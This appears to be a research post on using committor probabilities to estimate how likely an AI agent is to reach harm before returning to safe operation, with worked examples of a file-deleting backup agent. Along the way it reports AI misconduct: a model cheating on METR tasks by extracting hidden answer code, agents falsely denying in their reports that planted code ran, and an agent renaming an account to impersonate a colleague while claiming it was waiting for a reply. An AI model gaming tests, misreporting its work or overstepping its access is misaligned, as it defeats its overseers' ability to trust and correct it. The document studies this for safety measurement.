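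The last candidate is a fixed number of clean steps in a row. It needs a rule for which steps are clean and a counter in the state that resets to zero after a risky step. The number should depend on how quickly a hidden problem would show up in the agent's steps. Suppose half the runs that look normal again have recovered, and 2% of their steps are risky, while the other half have not recovered, and 30% of their steps are risky. About 16% of runs with five clean steps in a row have not recovered, compared with about 3% of runs with ten. Counting clean steps works only if the hidden problem affects the agent's steps. If the agent has scheduled a harmful job for midnight, every step before midnight may be clean.

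### What makes a good basin

The calculation sets the committor to 0 throughout $A$, so a run counts as safe as soon as it enters $A$. For this to be reasonable, the remaining risk of failure inside $A$ should be low. Runs should also stay there for a long time, and what they do next should depend little on how they entered.

Remaining risk makes sense only over a stated period. As *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) explains for reinforcement learning, if every step carries at least some fixed chance of an irreversible failure, the probability of avoiding one forever is zero. With a risk of 0.001 per step, about 63% of runs fail within 1,000 steps. Hardly any real agent could meet a requirement of no failures ever, but keeping the risk below 1% over the next 100 steps is achievable. A team can test this by starting new runs from states in $A$.

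Short stays in $A$ make the committor less useful. Suppose each excursion from $A$ has a 1% chance of ending in failure. An agent that makes two excursions in a day has about a 2% chance of failing that day, and an agent that makes 200 has about an 87% chance, but the committor at the start of an excursion is the same for both.

A language model agent's context can contain the full record of an earlier mistake, and that record can affect every later step until someone removes it. A molecule, by contrast, usually loses all trace of how it reached a form once it has stayed there long enough. If agents that have just deleted files are more likely to leave $A$ than agents that were only drafting a list, a single safe basin mixes two levels of risk, and a long stay in $A$ won't necessarily remove the difference.

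### Measuring how well a set holds its runs

Lindner and Hellmann (2018), in *Stochastic basins of attraction and generalized committor functions*, offer two ways to measure whether runs reach a set and stay there. In a system without noise, a set's basin of attraction contains every starting state from which the system eventually settles into the set. Noise may always knock the system out again, so they replace yes-or-no membership in the basin with a number between 0 and 1.

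Their first measure is the expected sojourn time. Let $X_k$ be the state after $k$ steps. For a run that starts in $x$,

$$s_N(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Pr_x(X_k \in A)$$

is the expected share of its first $N$ steps that it spends in $A$.

The other is an absorption probability. Suppose that at every step there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the run stops, wherever it happens to be. The probability that it is in $A$ when it stops is

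$$a_\varepsilon(x) = \varepsilon\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^k\,\Pr_x(X_k \in A).$$

The average time until the run stops is $1/\varepsilon$ steps, which acts as a horizon. Written as a column, $a_\varepsilon$ is the solution of

$$(I-(1-\varepsilon)P)\,a_\varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}_A,$$

where $P$ is the matrix of all the transition probabilities and $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 for states in $A$ and 0 for the others. The equation takes the same amount of work to solve for a long horizon as for a short one.

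Neither calculation ends when the run enters $A$, so a brief visit adds little to the result. The ordinary committor counts that visit as a complete return. A low value from either calculation can mean that runs rarely reach $A$ or that they soon leave it.

Suppose a run starts in $A$, has a 1% chance of leaving at each step, and never returns. Over a horizon of ten steps, the sojourn measure is 0.96 and the absorption measure is 0.92. Over 100 steps, they fall to 0.63 and 0.50, so a set that retains runs well during a ten-step job can do so poorly during a hundred-step one. As the horizon goes to infinity, the two measures approach the same value, and in well-behaved systems without noise they recover the ordinary basin of attraction.

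Both measures can be estimated without a transition matrix. For the absorption measure, one can start a run, stop it after a random number of steps drawn from the right distribution, and check whether it is in $A$. With 400 such runs and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.025. The same runs can be used to compare several candidates for $A$, but the errors will be correlated.

Lindner and Hellmann also allow a state to belong only partly to $A$. In their "fuzzy committors", every state has some probability of sending the run to each of two exits. This could help when a check of the environment is inconclusive, but each visit to a state is a new random draw. If the uncertainty is about a lasting fact, such as whether a file is missing, separate states for the two possibilities are better.

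Someone still has to choose which states count as safe operation, and Lindner and Hellmann acknowledge that their basins will generally depend on this choice. In an example inspired by power grids, they study a noisy chain of 16 oscillators and choose the region where every frequency is within 0.5 Hz of the synchronous state. They then measure how well the system returns to this region and stays there. The same approach suits agents. We can choose which states are acceptable and then measure whether the agent returns to them and stays there. Staying in a state for a long time isn't enough to make it safe, because an agent that deletes the last copy of a database and then waits forever for a broken server also stays where it is.

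### An objection from molecular simulation

The chemists McGibbon, Husic and Pande (2016), in *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics*, suggest finding the stable states from a model of the dynamics instead of choosing them beforehand. They argue that $A$ and $B$ are the modeller's constructs, and that no experimental measurement depends on where the modeller puts them. One could define a folded protein by its distance from a known crystal structure, by which of its parts touch or by how compact it is. Each definition is defensible and would give a slightly different committor. McGibbon and colleagues add, from their experience with large protein simulations, that the stable states can be hard to locate and define precisely.

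McGibbon and colleagues also give two points in favour of choosing the states. If the states are metastable, moving their boundaries changes many results very little, as long as the new states are also metastable. Researchers who already know the states also need much less data. It is unclear how far the first point helps with agents, because an agent's ordinary work may not be metastable in the way a folded protein is.

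Their alternative is also a poor fit for agents. It assumes that the process can get from any state to any other and, in the long run, makes each move as often as its reverse. Permanent loss of data breaks both assumptions. The method also looks for the slowest changes in the system, but an agent's slowest change might be from planning to writing code, which has little to do with danger.

The objection is strongest against the view that $A$ is a natural fact about the agent. For the backup agent, the company sets $A$ for a practical purpose, much like a speed limit, and several nearby values might be equally reasonable. The question is whether choosing another one would change the committor enough to matter.

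### Harm left behind

An agent can return to ordinary work and leave a harmful change in its environment. Suppose the backup agent schedules a job that deletes old files every night, then goes back to writing its report. All its later steps look normal. If $A$ requires only ordinary behaviour, the committor is 0, but the job may still delete the last copy of a database at midnight, even if the agent does nothing more or is no longer running.

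Such a run belongs in the intermediate region. Take the earlier deleting state, with probabilities of 0.6 for a return, 0.1 for loss and 0.3 for staying put, and suppose that one in ten returns leaves a nightly job behind. Suppose also that half of these jobs destroy a last copy before anyone removes them. The committor is then

$$q = 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.3q,$$

so $q$ is about 0.19 instead of 0.14.

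Checking for leftover harm requires records that the agent doesn't control. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) studied agents in workspaces where a planted file could run in place of a software module with the same name. The planted code ran in 62 trials. In 46 of these, the agent expressed some awareness of the risk, but only 13 final reports mentioned the problem. Three of those reports wrongly denied that the code had run, including one from a trial in which it had run 19 times.

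Inspecting the workspace at the end was unreliable too. The planted code left a marker file when it ran, but by the end of the trial this file was missing in six cases and overwritten in four. Independent file-system logs still contained the evidence. A definition of $A$ based only on the final files could therefore miss earlier events, including any copies or messages that had already left the workspace.

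No check can cover the whole environment, so the definition should list what its check covers. When Waghmare and Sufi tested Git, a system that tracks changes to files, they compared the branch, the working files, the changes waiting to be saved and any unfinished merge, but left out some internal history. The documented way to undo a saved change failed to restore an unfinished merge. A check of the working files alone could have missed this failure.

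For the backup agent, a reasonable $A$ might require that every database has a verified backup, that no scheduled job or shared link created by the agent remains, that the agent's deletion password has expired, and that its last ten steps were clean. A program could check each of these conditions. The agent need not finish the task, because an agent that gives up and leaves everything intact has also returned to safe operation. Ma and colleagues likewise consider stopping correct when no safe route remains. The drawback of such a strict definition is that some harmless runs will stop before meeting every condition and so end in neither $A$ nor $B$.

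## Runs that end in neither set

Agents often stop before they reach either set. The program that runs the agent may allow only 50 steps or half an hour, the model may refuse to continue, or a person may cancel the job. The committor at the point where the run stopped is still the probability that it would have reached the failure set before the safe basin if it had continued, but nobody can observe which it would have reached first.

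### Four ways to count a stopped run

Suppose 100 runs leave normal work. Five reach $B$, 75 return to $A$, and 20 stop early. (Run counts in this section are invented unless attributed to a named source.) There are four common ways to count the 20.

| Treatment | Failure share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5/100 = 5% | None of the 20 would have failed |
| Failure | 25/100 = 25% | All of the 20 would have failed |
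| Third outcome | 5/100 = 5%, with 75% returned and 20% stopped | Stopping is a real outcome of the system |
| Censored | 5/80 = 6.25% | The 20 would have failed as often as the other 80 |

If all 100 of these runs had continued, at least 5% and at most 25% of them would have failed. If that range is too wide to be useful, letting more runs finish would narrow it.

Counting the stops as a third outcome gives the same 5% as counting them as safe, but it doesn't imply that the other 95% returned. The stop becomes another absorbing state in the calculation. In the backup example, the deleting state has probabilities of 0.6 for a return, 0.1 for loss and 0.3 for staying put. If someone cancels the job with probability 0.05 at each step, the probability of staying put falls to 0.25. The run then fails first with probability $0.1/0.75$, or about 0.13, returns first with probability 0.80, and stops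 first with probability 0.07. Without cancellations, the committor was 0.14.

The choice between a third outcome and censoring depends on why the limit exists. If the company will run the agent with the same 50-step limit, stopping at step 50 is part of how the system behaves, and a third outcome describes it correctly. If the limit was only meant to save money during testing, the company needs to know what would have happened after step 50, so the runs are censored.

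Treating a run as censored keeps the steps before the stop, which still contain information. Suppose that all 100 runs began with the agent drafting its list of files. Sixty returned directly from drafting, and 40 went on to deleting. Of those 40, five lost data, 15 returned and 20 stopped early. Throwing away the 20 stopped runs gives 6.25% as before, but it removes half of the runs that reached the dangerous state. Keeping their early steps shows that 40% of all runs reached the deleting state. Of the 20 runs that reached it and have a known outcome, five failed, so the estimate is $0.4 \times 0.25$, or 10%.

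Even the 10% assumes that, among runs in the same state, those that stopped were no more likely to fail than those that continued. This is plausible for a fixed step limit if the state records everything relevant, but implausible for cancellations, since people tend to cancel runs that look bad. If half of the 20 would have failed, the true share is 15%.

Checking where each run stopped often makes the choice unnecessary. An agent that refuses before touching anything may already meet every condition for $A$, but one that refuses after deleting the last copy does not. The environment also keeps running after the agent stops. If a time-out ends the agent an hour after the deletion, the storage system will still keep the file for the rest of the seven days, and someone can check a week later whether the file was restored.

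### How much the treatment can matter

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to make a similar choice about runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated (METR, 2026). METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) describes this as the time people need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

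| Cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

These figures are time horizons, not committors, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement of what the model can do. But they show how much a result can change even when the runs stay the same. Discarding the doubtful runs is not a neutral choice. It left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which made the interval very wide. A step limit can damage a committor estimate in a similar way, because the runs that hit the limit are disproportionately long.

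METR published a newer capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks address the shortage of data at the top of the scale, but METR still has to decide how to count cheating.

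Unsuccessful attempts also cause problems when measuring how long tasks take humans. METR estimated how long a task takes by averaging the times of people who succeeded. This leaves out someone who gives up after six hours, even though the task would have taken them longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Similarly, a comparison between two versions of an agent may be more reliable than either version's failure share, but only if both versions stop early about equally often and for the same reasons.

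A reader can't make these corrections without knowing how many runs stopped before finishing. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, solved "every run it finished". That is a 100% success rate among finished runs, but the rate among all runs could be much lower.

### Task success and safety

Unfinished runs are easy to misclassify because "finished" can refer to the task or to the danger. The backup agent can end in four ways:

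| Task | Harm | Example | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | No | It deletes only the old backups and its password expires | $A$ |
| Finished | Yes | It deletes the old backups and a last copy with them | $B$ |
| Not finished | No | It refuses before deleting anything and its password expires | $A$ |
| Not finished | Yes | It deletes a last copy and then crashes | $B$ |

Here a run enters $B$ when it deletes a last copy. The task column doesn't affect $B$. Harmless runs that don't meet every condition for $A$, such as those that stop halfway with a working password, are in neither set.

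Using task failure as a substitute for $B$ can be very misleading. Suppose 100 runs include 60 that finish the task safely, 10 that finish it but do harm, 25 that stop early without doing harm, and 5 that stop early after doing harm. The task failure rate is 30% and the safety failure rate is 15%, but only 5 runs fail in both ways. Training the agent to give up less often could lower the task failure rate while raising the safety failure rate.

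*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls a task completed through violations a "corrupt success". It notes that many benchmarks score an agent that bypasses authorisation or makes up a confirmation the same as one that follows every required step. Its alternative judges whether the agent achieved the goal separately from whether its actions complied with policy and its statements matched the data it had seen. Not every corrupt success belongs in $B$. If $B$ is the loss of a last copy, a run with a made-up confirmation enters $B$ only if a last copy is lost.

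### TraceToChain

In April 2026, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* introduced TraceToChain, the most complete published method for turning agent logs into probabilities of this kind. Its two absorbing outcomes are task success and fatal failure, so it doesn't distinguish a safe success from a corrupt one. Replacing those outcomes with $A$ and $B$ wouldn't change the mathematics.

TraceToChain first turns each step of a run into a list of numbers, based on features such as the type of tool, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It then automatically groups similar steps, and each group becomes a state, such as "plan" or "retry". Finally, it counts how often each state leads to every other state, to success and to failure.

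Let $Q$ again be the matrix of moves between intermediate states, and let $r_+$ be the column of probabilities of succeeding on the next step. A run that succeeds within $d$ steps spends some number $t$ of moves among the intermediate states, from 0 to $d-1$, and then succeeds. Adding up these cases gives

$$R(d) = \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} Q^t r_+ = (I-Q^d)(I-Q)^{-1} r_+,$$

with one entry for each starting state. As $d$ grows, $Q^d$ shrinks to zero and the formula becomes the one for eventual success. Replacing $r_+$ with the probabilities of fatal failure gives the probability of failing within $d$ steps.

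A censored run contributes the moves observed before it stopped but is not counted as a success or a failure. This method gave 10% instead of 6.25% in the drafting example. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* warns that heavy censoring can make the estimated probabilities of ending too low. That should be a problem mainly when runs tend to stop just before they would have ended. If the probabilities of success and failure from a single intermediate state are too low by the same factor, the committor is still correct, but $R(d)$ is too low because the runs appear to take longer.

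TraceToChain accepts the chain only if it passes both a memory test and a test of when runs succeed. The memory test uses the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each extra parameter:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{AIC}} = -2(\ell_2-\ell_1) + 2(k_2-k_1).$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the one-step and two-step models, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are their numbers of parameters. The one-step chain passes if the result is positive. It passes the timing test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, if $p$ is above 0.05. The combined procedure accepted all 30 synthetic data sets generated from true one-step chains.

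The timing test is incomplete for safety because it uses only successful runs. A chain could predict the timing of successes perfectly and still have the wrong probability of failure. A $p$-value above 0.05 is also weak evidence when there are few runs, since even a poor model may pass.

The main validation tests the predicted success curve as well as timing. For each of seven agent designs, the program generated 400 synthetic runs from a known chain, with some noise and about 5% of runs censored. TraceToChain fitted its model to 200 of these runs and predicted the success curve, $R(d)$ for up to 50 steps, for the other 200. The largest error for any design was 0.053, the median was 0.048, and all seven passed the timing test. An error of five percentage points may be acceptable when predicting task success, but it is as large as the failure rate in the earlier example, where 5% of runs failed.

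These runs came from a Markov chain, so the validation shows that the method can recover such a chain but doesn't show that real agents behave like one. The method has not yet been tested on the raw logs of SWE-bench, where agents fix real software problems, or tau-bench, where they use tools while talking to customers. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves both for later because the features of each step first need stable definitions.

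### Failure within a fixed number of steps

Instead of asking what would have happened after the limit, one can ask only about failure before it. The finite-horizon committor $q_h(x)$ is the probability that a run now in $x$ reaches $B$ before $A$ and does so within the next $h$ steps. With no steps left, it is 1 in $B$ and 0 everywhere else. For an intermediate state with more steps left,

$$q_h(x) = \sum_y P(x,y)\,q_{h-1}(y),$$

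and as before $q_h$ is 0 on $A$ and 1 on $B$. One starts from $h=0$ and works backwards from the deadline. Helfmann, Ribera Borrell and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Transition Path Theory*, derive this equation in a more general form, in which the transition probabilities can differ from step to step. The solution always exists, even if some runs would never leave the intermediate region. For a process in its long-run equilibrium, they also prove that it approaches the ordinary committor as the time allowed grows.

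For the deleting state, with a probability $r$ of loss and $s$ of staying put,

$$q_h = \frac{r\,(1-s^h)}{1-s}.$$

The ordinary committor is 0.143 for both the original agent and one that is ten times slower, but their finite-horizon values are very different.

| Steps left | Original agent | Ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.074 |
| 50 | 0.143 | 0.139 |

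The value depends on the time left because a run near its deadline has fewer chances to fail. As the slower agent goes from ten steps left to one, its value falls from 0.074 to 0.010, even though it stays in the same dangerous state. The number of steps left therefore has to be part of the state, and a falling $q_h$ is not evidence that the agent has recovered.

The complement of $q_h$ is the probability that a run either returns safely or reaches the deadline in neither set, so the deadline is in effect a third outcome. With ten steps left, the slower agent has a 7% chance of failing, a 44% chance of returning and a 48% chance of still being in the deleting state at the deadline. SafetyDrift's five-step probabilities also have a finite horizon, but they don't use a safe basin.

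A short horizon can also change which route to failure looks most important. Helfmann and colleagues simulated a particle that could travel between two valleys directly, over a high barrier, or over lower barriers through a third valley, where it tended to get stuck. Most crossings went through the third valley when time was unlimited, but the direct route was more likely in a short time window. For an agent, a five-step horizon would cover the risk of immediate deletion but could miss the risk from a job scheduled for midnight.

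The agent may also behave differently because of the deadline. If its context says that three steps remain, it might skip its checks to finish. The more general equation can handle this with a separate transition matrix for each step, though each matrix is then estimated from less data. The sets can also change over time, for example when the recovery period for a deleted file ends.

### Agents in continuing roles

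An agent that manages a company's backups for years has no natural last step. The simplest unit to use instead of a run is the excursion, which starts when the agent leaves $A$ and ends when it next reaches $A$ or $B$. The company can then estimate the long-run failure rate from the committor and how often excursions start. If the agent spends 90% of its steps in $A$, leaves on 1% of those, and fails in one excursion out of seven, it enters $B$ about once every 800 steps. This rate makes sense only if the agent resumes work after a failure, for example because the company has repaired the damage and restarted it.

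Another option is a rolling horizon, where the company calculates at every step the probability of failure within the next 100 steps, or the next day. The time left is always the same, so the probability doesn't fall merely because a deadline is near. The window should be long enough to include slow failures, such as those caused by scheduled jobs.

Many continuing roles also follow a daily or weekly cycle. Helfmann et al. give a periodic version of the committor that depends on both the state and the point in the cycle. Suppose each step of the backup agent takes an hour and colleagues watch it for eight hours a day. While they are watching, the deleting state has its usual probabilities. During the other 16 hours, the probability of a return falls from 0.6 to 0.1, while the probability of loss stays at 0.1. The deleting state's committor is then 0.14 at the start of the working day, 0.25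 at the start of its last hour and 0.49 when the colleagues leave.

The model has to follow the agent throughout the cycle. Helfmann and colleagues warn that a chain recording the state only once per period will miss visits to $B$ in between. If the company counts any deletion of a last copy as failure but checks its storage only every morning, it will miss the failure when the agent deletes a file at noon and a colleague restores it by evening.

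## How moving a boundary changes committor values

When the backup agent starts deleting files, its committor is 0.14 if every deletion of a last copy counts as failure, and 0.03 if only permanent loss does. The agent and the storage system behave the same way in both cases. An exact formula gives the difference between two such values and shows which states are worth debating when people choose $A$ and $B$.

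### Enlarging the failure set

Suppose we add some states to $B$, call the larger set $B'$, and leave $A$ unchanged. Let $q$ be the committor under the old definition and $q'$ the committor under the new one. When a run from state $x$ first reaches $A$ or $B'$, it has returned under both definitions if it is in $A$, and failed under both if it is in the old $B$. The outcomes can differ only if it lands in an added state $y$, which counts as failure under the new definition. Under the old one, the run continues from $y$ and still fails first with probability $q(y)$, so the new definition adds only $1-q(y)$ to its probability of failure.

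Let $H(x,y)$ be the probability that $y$ is the first state the run reaches in $A$ or $B'$. Then

$$q'(x) - q(x) = \sum_{y \in B' \setminus B} H(x,y)\,\bigl(1-q(y)\bigr).$$

When states are added to the failure set, each one contributes an increase to the committor. That increase is the chance that a run reaches the added state before the safe basin or any other failure state, multiplied by the chance that a run from there would have returned to the safe basin under the old definition. The committor rises by the sum of these increases.

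In the backup example, the agent has a one-in-seven chance of deleting a last copy before it returns to normal work. If it does, someone restores the file with probability 0.79. Counting the deletion itself as failure raises the committor from 0.03 to 0.14, an increase of $1/7 \times 0.79$, or about 0.11.

If the Markov assumption fails, $q(y)$ has to be the average for runs that arrive from $x$.

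An added state makes a large difference only if runs often reach it and its old committor is well below 1. This makes it fairly safe to add points of no return. If every added state had an old committor of at least 0.85, then at least 85% of the runs that the new definition counts as failures would have failed under the old one too. So

$$q(x) \le q'(x) \le \frac{q(x)}{0.85}$$

for every state $x$ outside $B'$, and the committor there rises by at most 18% of its old value. A committor of 0.01 can become at most 0.012.

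### Enlarging the safe basin

The same argument works for a larger safe basin, $A'$. A run that lands in an added state $y$ now counts as a return, but under the old definition it would still have failed with probability $q(y)$. If $H(x,y)$ is now the probability that $y$ is the first state reached in $A'$ or $B$, then

$$q(x) - q'(x) = \sum_{y \in A' \setminus A} H(x,y)\,q(y).$$

The agent sometimes leaves a nightly deletion job behind when it returns to normal-looking work. From the deleting state, it has a chance of $0.06/0.7$, or about 0.086, of reaching this leftover-job condition first, and half of these jobs destroy a last copy. Adding the condition to $A$ lowers the committor by 0.043, from 0.186 to 0.143.

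If both sets grow at once, the change is the sum of the increases from the first formula minus the sum of the decreases from the second, with $H$ now measured to the first state in $A'$ or $B'$. The effects of separate changes don't simply add up, because one added state can prevent runs from reaching another. If every run must pass through state 1 to reach state 2, and state 1 is already in $B$, adding state 2 changes nothing for runs that start before state 1.

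When failures are rare, adding borderline states to $A$ is riskier than adding them to $B$. Suppose a company adds to $A$ every state with a committor of at most 0.05. No committor can fall by more than 0.05, but a small one can fall to 0. For example, suppose the backup agent first makes a plan, then drafts its list of files half the time and otherwise returns to normal work. Drafting has a committor of 0.04, so planning has one of 0.02. Once drafting is in $A$, planning's committor falls to 0, because every failure that starts with planning passes through drafting.

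These formulas explain why chemists often don't need to place their boundaries exactly. A molecule close to one of its two stable forms almost always settles into that form before it reaches the other. The committor there is therefore close to 0 or 1, and adding those configurations to the nearer set changes very little. *Unravelling Metastable Markovian Open Quantum Systems* (2023) notes that its theory of such systems does not depend on exactly which sets represent the two phases, as long as they meet certain constraints. McGibbon and colleagues made a similar point about metastable states. For agents, states near a boundary may have committors far from 0 or 1, and moving the boundary to include them could then change committor values substantially.

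### Risk that remains inside the safe basin

Inside $A$ the committor $q$ is 0 by definition, so computing it more accurately doesn't reveal any risk that remains there. *Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (Petersen, Lichtinger and Covino, 2026) presents a method whose typical error was only 0.007 on a two-dimensional test model. The method takes the definitions of the two states as inputs, so this error doesn't measure how well the states were chosen.

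The eventual failure probability $F$ includes what happens after a return. A run that ever fails must either reach $B$ before $A$, or enter $A$ first and fail later. Writing $H(x,a)$ for the probability that a run from $x$ enters $A$ before $B$ and does so at state $a$,

$$F(x) = q(x) + \sum_{a \in A} H(x,a)\,F(a).$$

$F$ doesn't depend on $A$. Enlarging $A$ lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount, so it only moves risk from one term to the other. Enlarging $B$ does change $F$, because more outcomes count as failure.

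Suppose that $F$ is at most $\delta$ everywhere in $A$. The chance of entering $A$ first is at most $1-q(x)$, so

$$0 \le F(x) - q(x) \le \delta\,\bigl(1-q(x)\bigr).$$

In the deleting state, the committor $q$ is about 0.143. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the eventual risk $F$ in that state is at most about 0.151, so $q$ approximates it well. If $F$ is exactly 0.05 throughout $A$, then $F$ is about 0.186 in the deleting state. When the agent moves from that state into $A$, $q$ falls from 0.143 to 0, while $F$ falls from 0.186 to 0.05.

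For an agent that works for years, $\delta$ may be close to 1, which makes the bound useless. But the same inequality holds for failure within a fixed number of steps, if $q$ and $F$ are both defined over those steps and $\delta$ is the largest chance of failing within them from anywhere in $A$.

### SafetyDrift with a safe ending

SafetyDrift's published model has no safe basin, so its runs can end only in a violation. To add a safe basin, suppose that each run has a 0.12 chance of ending safely before each move, and let $A$ be the set of runs that have ended this way. The 0.12 is an invented value, roughly one divided by 8.3, the average number of steps in Dhodapkar and Pishori's traces.

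With probability 0.88 the run continues and moves according to the published matrix, whose entries have two decimal places. If $B$ contains only "violated", the equation for the critical level is

$$q_C = 0.88\,(0.93\,q_C + 0.07),$$

so $q_C = 0.0616/0.1816$, or about 0.339. The elevated level can also lead to critical:

$$q_E = 0.88\,(0.81\,q_E + 0.12\,q_C + 0.07).$$

This again gives 0.339. From either level, the chance of a violation on the next move is 0.07, and the run otherwise stays within these two levels, so moving from elevated to critical makes no difference to the risk. (The exact tie is partly an accident of rounding.) The other two equations are

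$$q_M = 0.88\,(0.74\,q_M + 0.13\,q_E + 0.13), \qquad q_S = 0.88\,(0.54\,q_S + 0.32\,q_M + 0.14\,q_E),$$

which give about 0.439 for mild and 0.315 for safe.

Now add "critical" to $B$. Someone might do this because an agent at that level may have sensitive data and network access, even if it hasn't yet done anything irreversible. The elevated level then has a $0.12+0.07$ chance of failure on each move, so

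$$q'_E = 0.88\,(0.81\,q'_E + 0.19),$$

and $q'_E = 0.1672/0.2872$, or about 0.582. The equations for mild and safe keep their form, with $q'_E$ in place of $q_E$.

| Level | $B$ = violated | $B$ = critical or violated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Mild | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Elevated | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Critical | 0.34 | 1 | 0.66 |

The first formula explains the change in the elevated row. A run at that level has a probability of $0.88 \times 0.12/0.2872 = 0.368$ of reaching critical before it ends or violates. Under the old definition, a run at critical had a $1-0.339 = 0.661$ chance of ending safely. The product of these two probabilities, 0.243, is the increase from 0.339 to 0.582. Runs at the mild level reach critical first only 12% of the time, so their committor rises by much less.

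Ranked by committor, the mild level is more dangerous than the elevated level under the first definition but less dangerous under the second, even though the agents and their transition probabilities have not changed.

The first ranking is more secure than the second. The chance of violating on the next move is 0.13 from mild (95% interval 0.11 to 0.16) and 0.07 from elevated (0.05 to 0.09), and the intervals don't overlap. With the larger $B$, the two committors, 0.52 and 0.58, would be equal if the chance of entering $B$ on the next move were 0.16 from both levels, which the published intervals just allow.

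### The chance of ending safely

The 0.12 chance per step of ending safely is invented, and it matters as much as the choice of $B$. With $B$ as "violated", the committor from the critical state is 0.57 if that chance is 0.05 and 0.17 if it is 0.25.

| Chance of ending per step | Mild, $B$ = violated | Elevated, $B$ = violated | Mild, larger $B$ | Elevated, larger $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
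| 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The two levels swap order in every row, so the reversal does not depend on 0.12 being right, but the committor values do. By comparison, the 0.05 to 0.10 interval published for the chance of moving from critical to violated gives committors from about 0.27 to 0.42. Reporting only that sampling error would leave out most of the uncertainty.

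A small change in one step can have a large effect because a run may spend many steps at the same level. A run starting at critical visits that level 5.5 times on average, counting the first, before it ends or violates. Raising the chance of ending by 0.01 removes 1% of runs at each visit, and these would otherwise have violated with probability 0.385. The committor should therefore fall by about $5.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.385$, or 0.021, and the exact fall is 0.020. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a general version of this approximation for an agent's chance of success. It multiplies the expected number of visits to a changed state by the change there and by the value of what follows, and recommends using the result to decide which changes deserve a new benchmark run.

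The order of events within a step also changes the committor. If the agent moves first and the run can end only afterwards, the committor from the critical state is $0.07/0.1816$, or 0.385, instead of 0.339, because the run always has one more chance of a violation.

A 0.12 chance of ending seems too high. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's experiment, 186 of the 357 runs (52%) reached a violation, but the model with that chance predicts only 32% if every run starts at the safe level. A chance of about 0.06 would reproduce the 52%, and the committor from critical would then be about 0.52. The average run length is a poor basis for estimating this chance because it includes runs that reached a violation.

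The calculation also assumes that any run that ends without a violation is safe. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, the account still had the wrong name. A model that makes this assumption would put the run in $A$. If one in five of the SafetyDrift endings counted as safe left behind something that later caused a violation, the eventual failure probability from the critical state would be $0.34 + 0.66 \times 0.2$, or 0.47, while the committor would stay at 0.34.

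### States that should not share a label

The labels inside the intermediate region can distort the committor as much as a badly placed boundary can, because one label may cover situations with different risks.

*Unbiased estimation of equilibrium, rates, and committors from Markov state model analysis* (Russo, Copperman and colleagues, 2021) works out what the committor of a merged state should be. The natural answer is the share of visits to the merged state, over a very long run, after which the run reaches one set before the other. This is the average of the original states' committors, weighted by how often the run visits each state. The usual method merges the states, estimates one transition matrix and solves the committor equations, which generally gives a different answer.

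*Markov state models revisited* (Aristoff, Webber and Zuckerman, 2026) describes a small model that shows the difference. A process moves along a line of eight positions. At each step it goes left, goes right or stays, each with probability one third. If a step would take it off either end of the line, it stays where it is. Let $A$ be positions 1 and 2, and $B$ positions 7 and 8. The exact committors at positions 3 to 6 are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

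Merging positions 3 and 4 into one state, and 5 and 6 into another, gives two states with average committors of 0.3 and 0.7. In the merged model, a run in either state moves left with probability 1/6, moves right with probability 1/6 and stays with probability 2/3. Solving the committor equations for this model gives 0.33 and 0.67. The error arises because a run that crosses from the first merged state to the second always lands on position 5, where the committor is 0.6, but the merged model uses the average for positions 5 and 6, which is 0.7. More data would not remove the error, because an infinitely long run would give the same transition probabilities.

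Aristoff and colleagues also derive the exact error. For each merged state, they compare the true average committor with the value given by one step of the merged matrix. They multiply each discrepancy by the expected number of visits to that state and add the results. In the example, the two states' discrepancies are each 0.017 in size, with opposite signs. A run starting in the first state visits it four times on average and the second twice, so the total error is 0.033. As with a moved boundary, the largest errors come from states that a run visits often and whose values are far off.

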